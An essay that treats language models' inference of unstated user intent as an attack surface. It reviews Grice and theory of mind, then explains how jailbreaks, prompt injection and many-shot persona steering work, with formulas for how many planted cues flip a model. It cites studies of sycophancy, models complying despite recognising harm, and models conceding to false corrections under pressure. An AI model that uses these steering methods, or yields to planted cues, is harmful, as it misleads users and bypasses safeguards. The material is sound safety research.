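# Inference of Unstated User Intent as an Attack Surface in Language Models

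## Inferring what a speaker leaves unsaid

Pragmatic inference means using context and shared knowledge to work out what a speaker means or wants beyond the literal words. Language models now do a good deal of this, which raises a security question. If a model acts on hints, someone who wants bad behaviour from it can supply them, and a model that catches more hints may be easier to steer. An equally natural view is that a model that infers intent well should also be better at noticing attempts to manipulate it. Both views draw on ideas that philosophers and psychologists developed to explain how people understand one another, decades before such models existed.

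*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the question "Have you seen my phone?" with "Yes, I have seen your phone." That is a valid answer to the literal question. A person would more likely have said "it's in your bag", because they would infer that the speaker had lost the phone and wanted help finding it, even though the speaker said neither.

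### Implicature

The standard account of how listeners cross that gap comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and Barb answers "I have to work." She has not said that she is staying away, but Alan now knows it. (Strictly, Grice kept the term for things people convey by stating something, and the lost phone comes across through a question. The reasoning is much the same.)

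Grice observed that talk is usually a joint effort. Under his Cooperative Principle, each party expects the other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He sorted the more specific expectations into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose needs and no more. Quality means not saying what one believes false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought these expectations were reasonable for anyone with an interest in communicating, rather than matters of etiquette. He found the same expectations in other shared work. For example, a person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

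The maxims help a hearer work out what a speaker means when a remark seems to break one of them. A driver standing beside a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner." The answer literally states only where the garage is. That would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that it might. Grice generalised the driver's reasoning. The hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, and the speaker could not be cooperating without believing something beyond what they said. The speaker knows the hearer can work this out and has done nothing to stop the hearer from thinking it, so the speaker means the further thing too. To reason this way, the hearer needs the words, the maxims, the context and some background knowledge, and must assume that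 the speaker has access to them too.

Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the listener infers the message from the breach itself. Grice called this flouting. For example, a teacher writing a reference for a philosophy job says only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know that this is far too little, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

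An implicature is always a revisable guess. Barb could add "But I might be able to leave early" and withdraw the implied refusal without contradicting herself. Grice also accepted that several different suppositions might explain how the speaker is cooperating, and that the list of them may be open. As his critics have argued, his reasoning explains inferences that people already make better than it predicts which ones they will make. For example, people infer from "some athletes smoke" that not all do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have said "all" if it were true. But the same reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, would show that the speaker means to deny that *several* athletes smoke, and nobody hears the sentence that way.

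The most important difficulty for security is that the procedure assumes the speaker is cooperating. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. In the encyclopedia's courtroom example, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he replies that he took his mother to the hospital that day. The reply may be true, but jurors who competently draw the normal inference will believe he was not at the bank, while a juror who took the reply literally would learn only about the hospital trip.

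### Presuppositions and indirect requests

"Have you seen my phone?" also presupposes, or takes for granted, that the speaker has a phone. "She stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke. The usual test for a presupposition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry, is to embed the sentence in a negation, a question or a "maybe". "She hasn't stopped smoking", "Has she stopped smoking?" and "Maybe she has stopped smoking" no longer claim that she stopped, but they still take for granted that she used to smoke. A presupposition is also harder to take back than an implicature. A speaker can say "The knave stole most of the tarts, in fact he stole them all", but not "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave".

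Listeners commonly accept a presupposition that is new to them. If someone mentions "Fred's sister" to people who did not know Fred had a sister, they will rarely object and will simply assume that he has one. Linguists call this accommodation. It works best when the new information is neither contentious nor remarkable, which limits what a speaker can slip in, though a good deal of false information is unremarkable. Questions with false presuppositions are common enough to appear in the datasets researchers use to test question-answering programs. Ruis and colleagues cite the example of asking which linguist invented the lightbulb.

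Finally, the phone question is an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one act by performing another. Here, the speaker requests help by asking a question. The classic example is "Can you pass the salt?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry adds "you are standing on my foot", which normally amounts to a demand to move. The philosopher John Searle explained why some questions work as requests and others do not. As the publisher John Benjamins summarises his account, a request makes sense only if the hearer can comply, so a question about that ability points to the request. Similarly, the hearer must have seen the phone to be able to say where it is.

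Listeners can also infer more than a speaker meant. Someone who remarks on the fine weather while secretly hoping for the salt has not asked for it, because no listener could have recognized the intention. When a friend asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?", the smoker may hear a suggestion to quit. But the friend may only have revealed a hope, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether that counts as suggesting anything. In such cases the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said those words at that moment, and the best explanation available to the hearer can still be wrong.

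### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. In *At the heart of human communication*, Bambini and Lecce (2025) describe the false-belief task, the test psychologists have relied on most. A child predicts where a character will look for an object when the character is mistaken about its location, or what someone will expect to find in a candy box that holds pencils. The task doesn't require anyone in the story to speak, whereas pragmatic inference starts from an utterance and recovers what the speaker means by it.

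For Grice, pragmatics and theory of mind are closely related, since a speaker's meaning is a kind of intention and an intention is a mental state. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson went further and treated pragmatics as a component of mind-reading. The clinical evidence fits that view poorly. Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, reviewed studies of schizophrenia in which a significant share of people with pragmatic impairments had no trouble with theory of mind, and studies of bulimia nervosa and alcoholism that found the reverse. Some of the results conflict. In one study of schizophrenia, scores on a false-belief task predicted how well patients understood irony but not metaphor; in another, the scores were associated with understanding metaphor but not irony. Bosco and colleagues also object that many studies used irony or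 indirect requests to measure theory of mind, which nearly guarantees a correlation between theory of mind and pragmatic ability.

Understanding some hints may not require mind-reading. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* argues that a hearer can conclude from "I have already had breakfast" that the speaker does not want a coffee and a croissant, without explicitly representing anything in the speaker's mind. Bambini and Lecce conclude that the relationship between mind-reading and understanding hints varies with age, the task and the people tested. A language model's high score on false-belief stories is therefore weak evidence about how it handles hints, and vice versa.

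### What a model can infer about a user

A cue is any feature of the input that is evidence about the speaker, the speaker's aims or the expected kind of reply. One short message can contain cues to all three. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) uses the message "I don't know how to start this assignment" to illustrate a veiled request for guidance, as opposed to a request for information or a plain expression of feeling. So the user means roughly "help me begin".

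The message is also evidence about the user, who is probably a student and perhaps a young one. Models are good at guessing such traits. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reports work in which models accurately inferred a writer's age, gender, education and social status from text, even after researchers had anonymised it. In another study in the survey, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict such traits from a model's internal activity. The classifiers averaged 80% accuracy on real human conversations and improved as a conversation went on.

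A model may also infer *what kind of respondent the user expects*. The student seems to want something like a patient tutor. A novelist who asks for a villain's threatening speech expects a reply in the villain's voice, but is not threatening anyone. A model could correctly infer the role the novelist has in mind and still be badly wrong about the novelist. Similarly, the assignment request may come from a parent typing on a child's behalf, and a model that mistook the parent for the student would still have understood the request well enough.

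Inferring what a user wants does not determine how a model responds. A shop assistant may understand that a fifteen-year-old is hinting at beer and still refuse to sell it. Similarly, a network's internal activity can contain information about the user whether or not the reply uses it. Hota and Jokinen found that people rated replies as more relevant and of better quality when the prompt led the model to make the implied intent explicit. This may mean that the models could already draw the inference but were not using it, though the prompts also contained other guidance. Hota and Jokinen present the result as evidence for a prompting method rather than as a measure of what the models understand unaided.

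### Training, personas and attacks

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that this teaches it to simulate many different characters, since the writing is full of them. The result, called a base model, continues text more readily than it answers questions. Instruction training then teaches it to respond to requests, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Early models may also have learned much of their ability to understand implicature from instruction training. Of the models that Ruis and colleagues tested, those trained on a separately written instruction for each example did far better than the rest. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language account of the same proposal, describes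 a chat as a script with a "User" part and an "Assistant" part, in which the model writes the Assistant's lines. Later training promotes lines in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppresses lines in which it is ineffective or harmful.

A model's persona is the character its replies express. The Assistant is the default persona, but models can adopt others. Anthropic's *assistant axis* reports that, in all three models examined, personas differed mainly in how Assistant-like they were, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many requests. For example, a model that is rude to everyone who writes in a certain style has a disposition, though one rude reply alone doesn't establish this.

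Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but its behaviour still depends on its input. When Ruis and colleagues placed five solved examples of implicature before each test question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from about 58% to 69% with no change to its weights. A change in behaviour that comes only from the input is called in-context learning.

Inferring what a speaker leaves unsaid also gives attackers an opening. An attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can reach and use, such as the login forms on a website. For a language model, it includes any text the model reads and, if the worry about hints is right, the conclusions it draws from that text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads on someone's behalf,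 such as a web page, and the model treats them as commands, so the user may well be the victim. Researchers score both by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the unwanted behaviour according to a stated judge. For prompt injection, that rate fell over time as training methods improved, according to the *International AI Safety Report (2025)*.

A school homework chatbot, for example, might be instructed to give pupils hints but never full solutions, and to help teachers with whatever they need. A user pastes in a worksheet and writes, "Thirty of these to mark by Monday," without asking for anything. A perceptive model infers that the user is a teacher who wants an answer key, and writes one. This saves time for a teacher but gives a pupil the answers to the homework. A program that took the message literally would be no use to either. How strongly the message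 should count as evidence that the user is a teacher depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a teacher is to write it than a pupil is. A more perceptive model might also remember that the same user had asked what a denominator was twenty minutes earlier, which suggests a pupil.

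## The argument that better inference creates exposure

A pupil can type "Thirty of these to mark by Monday" as easily as a teacher can, and the better a homework chatbot is at catching the hint, the likelier the pupil is to get an answer key. The general form of this worry has four premises:

1. Models are getting better at inferring unstated intent from few cues.
2. What a model infers changes how it behaves, and not only what it understands.
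3. An attacker can supply the cues cheaply.
4. Safeguards do not improve at the same rate.

If all four hold, then fewer and subtler cues will suffice to steer a model as models improve.

*MotiveBench* (2025), a test of how well models explain why people act as they do, gives some support to the claim that inference is improving. Models with 6 to 13 billion weights often gave superficial answers, and those with 70 billion or more did best. However, the test uses characters in written scenarios, and inferring the motives of the person typing may be harder.

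It is less obvious that a model will act on what it infers. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested several models using only text, mostly commercial models at their default settings, and catalogued 41 risk patterns. In one recurring failure, a model pieced together a sensitive plan from indirect cues and then answered as if someone had asked for it. Schwarz argues that this happens because a guess about what the user wants passes unchecked from one stage of processing to the next and ends up working like an instruction.

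Cues are easy to fake because a model receives nearly everything as text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces many attacks to natural language serving at once as "data, instruction, policy, evidence, and executable plan". Models that can read longer inputs also take in more text from untrusted sources. Some evidence is harder to fake, such as a teacher's login, which a pupil can't produce just by writing like a teacher.

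Some safeguards keep up with better inference more reliably than others. The survey notes that a defence that relies on a model to classify intent will sometimes misclassify it, and recommends fixed controls on what a model can do with its output. A homework service that releases answer keys only to verified staff accounts is equally safe however well its chatbot reads hints. Training has also helped, as the falling success rate of prompt injection shows. However, Schwarz found that the models best at reconstructing disguised requests could also be the most likely to act on them when guardrails did not intervene at the same stage. Schwarz also reports counterexamples, and the data cover four models over three weeks in 2025.

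### How cues add up

To say how many fewer cues an attacker would need, one needs a model of how cues combine. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one. They describe a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular persona, as against everything that does not fit it. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

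log posterior odds = log prior odds + accumulated evidence

For an ideal reasoner with independent examples, each example would add the same amount. Language models gain less and less from each further example, following a power law that research on many-shot jailbreaking had already found. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence from N examples grow as γN^(1−α). Here γ is the weight of the evidence, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose force. With b for the log prior odds, the probability that the model behaves in line with the concept is

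p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + γN^(1−α)))

This probability follows an S-curve as a function of N^(1−α). Early examples barely change behaviour, because long odds are still long after they have halved a few times. Near even odds, the same amount of evidence changes behaviour much more. After that the curve flattens, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The main test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset contains 1,000 statements, and the model must answer whether it would say each one. The persona's answer is "yes" for half and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing. The researchers filled the input with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would, and measured the probability of a persona-matching answer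 to a new question. They also varied activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with a concept. In the equation, steering adds a constant to the log odds, which amounts to changing the prior.

The equation used four numbers fitted for each dataset. On held-out data, the correlation between its predicted probabilities and the observed ones averaged 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's answers would become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size and the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave much the same result, although the larger model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, while the smaller models often needed more.

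The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence about how examples accumulate than it appears. The researchers held out some steering strengths but no numbers of examples, so every number of examples in the test also appeared in the data used to fit the equation. Most of the models were small, and the main tests allowed only yes or no answers, though a task with three possible labels also fitted well (0.96). The equation describes averages over 100 sequences of examples, so a single conversation may depart from it. Each example also openly showed the assistant behaving like the persona. Subtler hints about who a user is may add up in the same way, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test that.

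The equation sets the probability of a persona-matching answer equal to the belief in the persona, so it already assumes that inference changes behaviour. Its success is therefore not independent evidence for that premise of the exposure argument.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model reasons by Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar law to seven instruction-trained models, along with three formulas that have no basis in Bayes' rule. The average errors were nearly the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160 for the best of the others. In small models that the researchers had trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%. The researchers conclude that the Bayesian account is compatible with how models behave, but they do not claim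 to have proved it.

### A worked example

Suppose a homework service receives 1,024 messages from ordinary pupils for every one from a teacher, and each cue, such as a mention of marking, is twice as likely in a teacher's message as in a pupil's. The odds that the sender is a teacher start at 1:1024 and double with each cue. After five cues they are 1:32, a probability of about 3%. After ten they are even, and after fifteen they are 32:1, or about 97%. Someone who tested the chatbot with only five cues would see almost no effect.

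A more perceptive model notices details that the other model missed in the same cues, so each cue has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the model reaches even odds after five. The attack now takes half as many cues, even though the attacker is no cleverer and the safeguards are no weaker.

This assumes that the cues are independent, but hints of one kind rarely are. Someone who mentions marking is likely to mention deadlines and class sizes too. If the evidence grows only as the square root of N (an α of one half), the less perceptive model needs 100 cues and the more perceptive one needs 25. Diminishing returns make both models harder to steer but also make the difference in perceptiveness matter more, because doubling the evidence in each cue now cuts the number of cues needed to a quarter.

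The same arithmetic applies to a persona, and there safety training can help by lowering the prior. Reducing the odds by another factor of 1,024, to about one in a million, has the following effect:

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio of each cue | Cues to reach even odds, evidence growing as N | Cues to reach even odds, evidence growing as √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1,024 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1:1,024 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
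| 1:1,048,576 | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 1:1,048,576 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

Making the persona a thousand times less likely at the start therefore doubles the number of independent cues an attacker needs, or quadruples it under the square-root rule. This is useful protection if inputs are short, but raising each cue's likelihood ratio from 2 to 4 cancels it exactly.

In practice, training seems to change mainly the prior. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the model could still pick up that behaviour from examples just as well, and with enough examples it still behaved harmfully.

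Training may even make each cue more telling. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Let w be the weight of the ill-behaved part, and let D be a lower bound on the average evidence that a sentence from it gives about which part is speaking. They prove that some input will bring out the bad behaviour, with a length in sentences of

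(log(1/w) + a constant) / D

The constant depends on how closely the model must match the ill-behaved part. If w is above zero, some input will work, however small w is. Lowering w lengthens that input only logarithmically, and raising D shortens it. In experiments on Llama 2 13B, D was about five times as high in the safety-trained version as in the version without such training. One possible reason is that a rude sentence is a much stronger signal in a model that is otherwise reliably polite. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training has this effect in general. They could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they estimated D using a copy they had trained to behave badly.

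### When the cues look planted

So far the chatbot has considered only two explanations for the cues, that the user is a teacher or that the user is an ordinary pupil. It could also consider that the user is a pupil posing as a teacher, or more generally that the user is trying to manipulate it. Suppose posers are a quarter as common as teachers, which may be too low an estimate. The prior odds of a poser against an ordinary pupil are then 1:4096. Suppose also that the chatbot then receives five cues.

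The first model can't tell planted cues from genuine ones. It assumes that a teacher and a poser are each four times as likely as an ordinary pupil to produce any given cue. After five cues, it assigns a 44% probability that the user is a teacher, 44% that the user is an ordinary pupil and 11% that the user is a poser.

Now suppose the model gets better at inference and learns that real teachers seldom mention their job in every sentence. Each cue is still four times as likely from a teacher as from an ordinary pupil, but it is eight times as likely from a poser. The probability that the user is a poser rises to 80%, and the probability that the user is a teacher falls to 10%.

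But better inference could also make the model less safe. If posers imitate teachers perfectly, a sharper reading raises both ratios to 8, and the model ends up 78% confident that it is talking to a teacher and only 20% confident that it is talking to a poser. The model reads the cues better in both cases, but whether this makes it safer depends on whether the additional detail separates planted cues from genuine ones, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

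More cues of the same kind don't help the model if the attacker imitates a teacher perfectly. The teacher remains four times as probable as the impostor, however many cues arrive. The model would need evidence that the attacker didn't control, such as the same user's question about denominators twenty minutes earlier. It could also respond to the remaining 20% chance of an impostor by asking for a staff login, which may be justified if giving away the answers would do serious harm and asking would cause little inconvenience.

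People take a speaker's agenda into account, at least when they know about it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all five revealed one, and participants knew which verdict the contestant wanted. If a contestant who wanted "longer" revealed a six-inch stick, it was weak evidence for that verdict when taken literally, but it also suggested that the contestant had no longer stick to show. Two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. For them, weak evidence moved the average judgement away from the contestant's preferred verdict, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third barely changed their judgements.

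Barnett and colleagues explain this with a model of a listener who assumes that the speaker wants both to inform and to persuade. Setting the weight on persuasion to zero gives Grice's cooperative speaker. In simulations, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, found that credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but could easily be misled by speakers who told selective truths. Vigilant listeners got closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuading them, but took longer. A vigilant chatbot would similarly make it harder for honest teachers to get answer keys.

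The exposure argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that as models get better at picking up hints, they do not get equally good at noticing when someone has planted them.

### Three rival views

People who accept that assumption hold that *skill creates exposure*. They predict that, given equal safety training, models that read hints better will need fewer planted hints to be steered, and that the gap between good and poor readers will be widest for the subtlest hints. This is almost certainly right among the poorest readers, because a model that can't decode a disguised request can't carry it out. That may explain some of the pattern that Schwarz found. It is less clear that exposure keeps growing once a model understands nearly everything people hint at.

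Others hold that a lack of skill creates exposure. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) interprets both jailbreaking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as failures of vigilance, in which the model did not weigh what someone said against that person's likely motives. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, similarly use pragmatics to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) proposes one mechanism, using a formal model of a listener who can track only a limited number of layers of who believes or claims what. When a message exceeds that limit, the listener falls back on a shallower reading and becomes easier to mislead.

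This view predicts that attacks will succeed less often as inference improves, and that training models to infer intent will make them safer. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that such training does improve models that classify requests as safe or harmful, but an assistant also has to decide how to respond. The view also has to explain why vigilance seems fragile. According to a later summary, Wu, Liu and colleagues found in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that models weigh a speaker's incentives very well in controlled experiments but do worse on realistic material such as online advertising.

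These two views could each be right about a different range of ability. A model that misses all hints is safe from them. If models learn to catch hints before they learn to suspect them, exposure would rise with ability at first and fall later. Two studies could then correctly reach opposite conclusions if they tested models of different ability.

Inference and exposure may also be largely independent, because models often understand what is going on and comply anyway. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best deal from listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Working alone, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Advice from another model that secretly aimed to make them fail cut this by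 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave average ratings of −0.47 when the advice was malicious and 0.54 when it was helpful, which suggests they could generally tell the two apart.

Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust rather than an inability to assess the adviser's intentions. But the models rated the value of an action, which they could judge without any view about the adviser. Asking for a rating may also prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made. The researchers found no significant correlation between a model's success working alone and its success under malicious advice (r = 0.28), but with only 18 combinations of model and task, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

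As a remedy, the researchers used a separate query, which left out the adviser's arguments, to rate each advised action. They then used the rating to update an estimate of whether the adviser meant well. Under their formula, a single rating of −0.47 favours malice by a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. This restored 36 percentage points of success under malicious advice without changing the models' weights, compared with 18 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. Both measures reduced success by about 16 percentage points when the advice was good. In effect, the researchers added the hypothesis of manipulation to the calculation by hand, and the models already had most of the ability needed to use it.

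Two other studies found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing it. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. In 90% of responses, the models at least partly identified the harmful intent in a video, so failing to recognise the harm can't fully explain why they were vulnerable. *SafeDepth* (2026) examined a system that adjusts how much computation it spends on each piece of text. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity had already flagged the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. That figure may not apply to ordinary models, because skipping some of the computation could itself undo a refusal.

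If a model's skill at inferring intent is independent of its vulnerability to attack, scores on inference tests should predict little about attack success, and developers would gain more by changing how the model acts on its inferences than by making those inferences more accurate.

### What a decisive test would measure

A comparison between a large model and a small one can't settle the dispute, because the two also differ in safety training, prior tendencies and general competence. A better test would start from several copies of one model and train some of them to read hints in harmless conversations. Researchers would then count how many planted cues it took for each copy to show the unwanted behaviour half the time. They could also fit the full S-curve relating the number of cues to the probability of the behaviour, to check whether the training had changed the weight of each cue or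 only shifted the prior.

A test should keep the task the same and vary the evidence about intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does this with benign, ambiguous and malicious framings, and reports that current models struggle to adjust their help to match. To test the exposure argument, researchers would also need pairs of requests in which the same cues are genuine in one and planted in the other, with evidence elsewhere in the conversation that shows which cues are planted. Without these pairs, a model that ignored every cue would get a perfect safety score, even though it would be useless to real teachers.

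Scoring should also separate discrimination from a general readiness to give in. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) does this for models whose users dispute an answer. It records how often a model concedes when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It then uses these two rates to calculate d′, which measures how well the model tells the two situations apart, and c, which measures its general reluctance to concede.

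When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded 56% of the time if they were right and 5% of the time if they were wrong. When users simply persisted, the rates rose to 83% and 21%. The model distinguished valid corrections from invalid ones equally well in both cases (d′ = 1.72), but it was more willing to concede when users persisted (c fell from 0.73 to −0.07) and four times as likely to accept an invalid correction. The attack success rate alone would have made this look like a decline in the model's ability to tell valid corrections from invalid ones.

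The same two measures, applied to genuine and planted cues, would distinguish the three views. If skill creates exposure, the copies with extra training should give in after fewer planted cues, with little or no gain in d′. If lack of skill is the problem, d′ should rise and the planted cues should lose their effect. If skill and exposure are independent, the trained copies should describe users' intentions more accurately but still give in after about as many planted cues as before.

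## Do models infer unstated meaning better than before?

The exposure argument depends on models getting better at inferring unstated intent from few cues. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by checking whether a model understands what one character implies to another or can keep track of what a character believes. Models have clearly improved on the easier tests of both, but it is much less certain that they have become better at inferring what a user wants from a sparse hint.

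### A yes-or-no test of implicature

In 2022, Ruis and colleagues turned short exchanges into a test that a computer can score. In one item, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday, and he answers that he has to work. The researchers gave each model the exchange in two versions, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". Only the last word differs, so they could directly compare how probable the model found each version. The model passed if it gave the "no" version the higher probability. This is fairly lenient, because the model passed even if it would rather have continued the sentence in some other way. (The researchers could not see these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to answer yes or no.)

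The test contains 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. Some of their errors came from exchanges with more than one reasonable reading, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

Without solved examples in the input, models with only pretraining scored 51% to 61%. BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on ordinary dialogue, did no better, scoring 53%. Two models whose instruction training used one annotator-written instruction per dataset scored 56% and 61%. OpenAI's earlier models, trained with a separate instruction for each example, scored 71% to 72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%.

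OpenAI did not publish how it trained these models, so the best evidence that the type of instruction training mattered comes from another company, Cohere. With five solved examples in the input, Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model scored 65% before training on individual instructions and 75% afterwards. Size mattered too, but mostly in combination with this training. Across four sizes of one OpenAI series, accuracy without solved examples rose from 56.5% to 72.3%. No other series improved significantly with size unless the input contained solved examples.

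When Ruis and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the solved examples with random ones, the two models they tried did no worse. The examples had apparently helped these models by showing them what format to answer in. GPT-3's rise from 58% to 69% may have the same explanation, in which case it is little evidence of how well GPT-3 understands hints.

Some implicatures hardly depend on context. If someone asks "You know all these people?" and the answer is "Some", the speaker nearly always means "not all". Others are context-heavy, such as "I've gotta get up early", which works as a refusal of a nightcap only because people who rise early don't want to stay up drinking. Models, like people, often did worse on the context-heavy items. GPT-4 beat Cohere's model mainly on the context-free items, and the two were about level on the context-heavy ones. Hints about who a user is and what they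 want will usually be context-heavy, so the overall scores may overstate progress on the inferences that matter for security. However, the researchers labelled only 94 items as context-heavy.

GPT-4 scored 86.5%, level with the average person, when given five worked examples of reasoning. One exchange that models persistently got wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?", answered by "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 failed this in all six wordings when it answered immediately, but passed in five of the six when it reasoned first.

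### How training builds the skill

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reran the test on newer models that had only been pretrained. The table shows its results beside those of Ruis and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | Pretraining only | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | Pretraining only | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | Pretraining only | 69.5% |
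| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | Pretraining only | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 (32 billion) | Pretraining only | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 | With instruction training | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, shown worked reasoning | With instruction training | 86.5% |
| People | | 86.2% |

The smallest Qwen3 model scored higher than GPT-3 despite having almost 300 times fewer weights. Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger and better collections of training text. This is plausible, since Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens (word fragments), among the largest totals any developer has reported. But the test exchanges had been public since 2020, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training, and memorization could account for a few points of the improvement.

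Yu and colleagues also built a harder test. Each item gives two replies that convey the same basic answer. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague says "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", and another says "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain in its own words what the speaker intended and why someone might prefer one reply to the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten against a reference answer.

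The researchers compared 22 models at three stages: after pretraining, after supervised training on sample responses, and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses ranked by people or other models. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6 after pretraining alone. After preference training, models generally scored 8 or more. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the judge preferred the supervised version to the pretrained one 74% of the time, and the preference-trained version to the supervised one 68% of the time. For the largest OLMo 2 model, however, the judge slightly preferred the explanations from before supervised training.

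The judge's most common reason for preferring an explanation was that it went beyond the literal meaning to the speaker's goal. A judge could also reward polished prose, which preference training encourages. GPT-4o also wrote the reference explanations, although the researchers checked them and discarded about half of the items. Human ratings of a sample correlated fairly well with the judge's scores (0.65 to 0.85), so the improvement is probably not just the result of one OpenAI model's stylistic bias.

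If Yu and colleagues are right, a model's ability to infer unstated intentions comes from the same pretraining and preference training that make it a good assistant. A developer would then have trouble building an assistant that is poor at inferring intentions but good at much else.

### Missing hints and over-reading them

Implicature is only part of pragmatics, and models have been less consistent on the rest. Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on *PUB*, their set of 28,000 multiple-choice questions covering implicature, presupposition and reference (what a word such as "here" points to). On presupposition, the best model scored about 15 percentage points below people. In one item, a hotel guest demands a different room because "I'm knee-deep in cockroaches!" Asked whether the guest was assuming the room was unhygienic,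 the largest Llama 2 model answered that this was not a valid assumption.

The models' performance also depended on how the researchers posed the problem. People were equally good at spotting agreement and sarcasm in the same set of figurative remarks, while the larger models were on average 13 points worse at spotting sarcasm than agreement. For example, when one speaker called a book "a quick, entertaining read" and another replied "True, Reading the book is a fun little jog", Llama 2 classified the reply as sarcastic disagreement.

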